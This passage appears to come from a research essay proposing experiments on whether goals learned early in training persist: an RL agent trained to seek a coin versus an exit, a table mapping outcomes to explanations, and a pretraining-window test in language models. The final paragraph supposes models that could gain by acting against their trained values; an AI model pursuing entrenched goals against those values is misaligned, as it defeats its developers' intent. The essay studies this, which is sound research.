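One version of the final phase would keep the coin and exit apart, so that the levels clearly contradict exit-seeking, and another would always place the coin beside the exit. Each version would run once with the learning rate restored to its starting value and once with it left low. Training would continue until the agents' choices stopped changing. A control with random weights would train only in the final phase.

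The researchers would also have to check that every agent can still detect both objects, for example by training a simple classifier on its internal activity. Otherwise, damaged perception could be mistaken for a fixed goal. Agents that collect their own experience can end up with different training data, so some runs should use recorded play to give all agents the same data.

The possible results would point to different explanations:

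| Result after the final phase | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only early windows leave an effect, even with clear levels and a restored learning rate | A critical period for goals |
| Early windows leave an effect only when the learning rate stays low | Small steps preserve the early goal |
| Windows leave an effect only when the coin lies beside the exit | The later data cannot tell the goals apart |
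| The latest windows leave the largest effect | Recency |
| All windows leave the same effect | The amount of training, whatever its timing |

To test for a critical period in language models, researchers could put the reflections of Minder and colleagues into a window covering a tenth of pretraining and vary its position across runs, from the beginning to the end. A constant learning rate during pretraining would keep the step size the same in every window. After identical later training, the test should include long tasks in which the model could gain by acting against the values in the reflections. Each position would also need several random seeds. In the experiment of Lu and colleagues, the 3.0-point protection after 504 billion tokens had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so with a single run at each position, random variation could easily look like a critical period.
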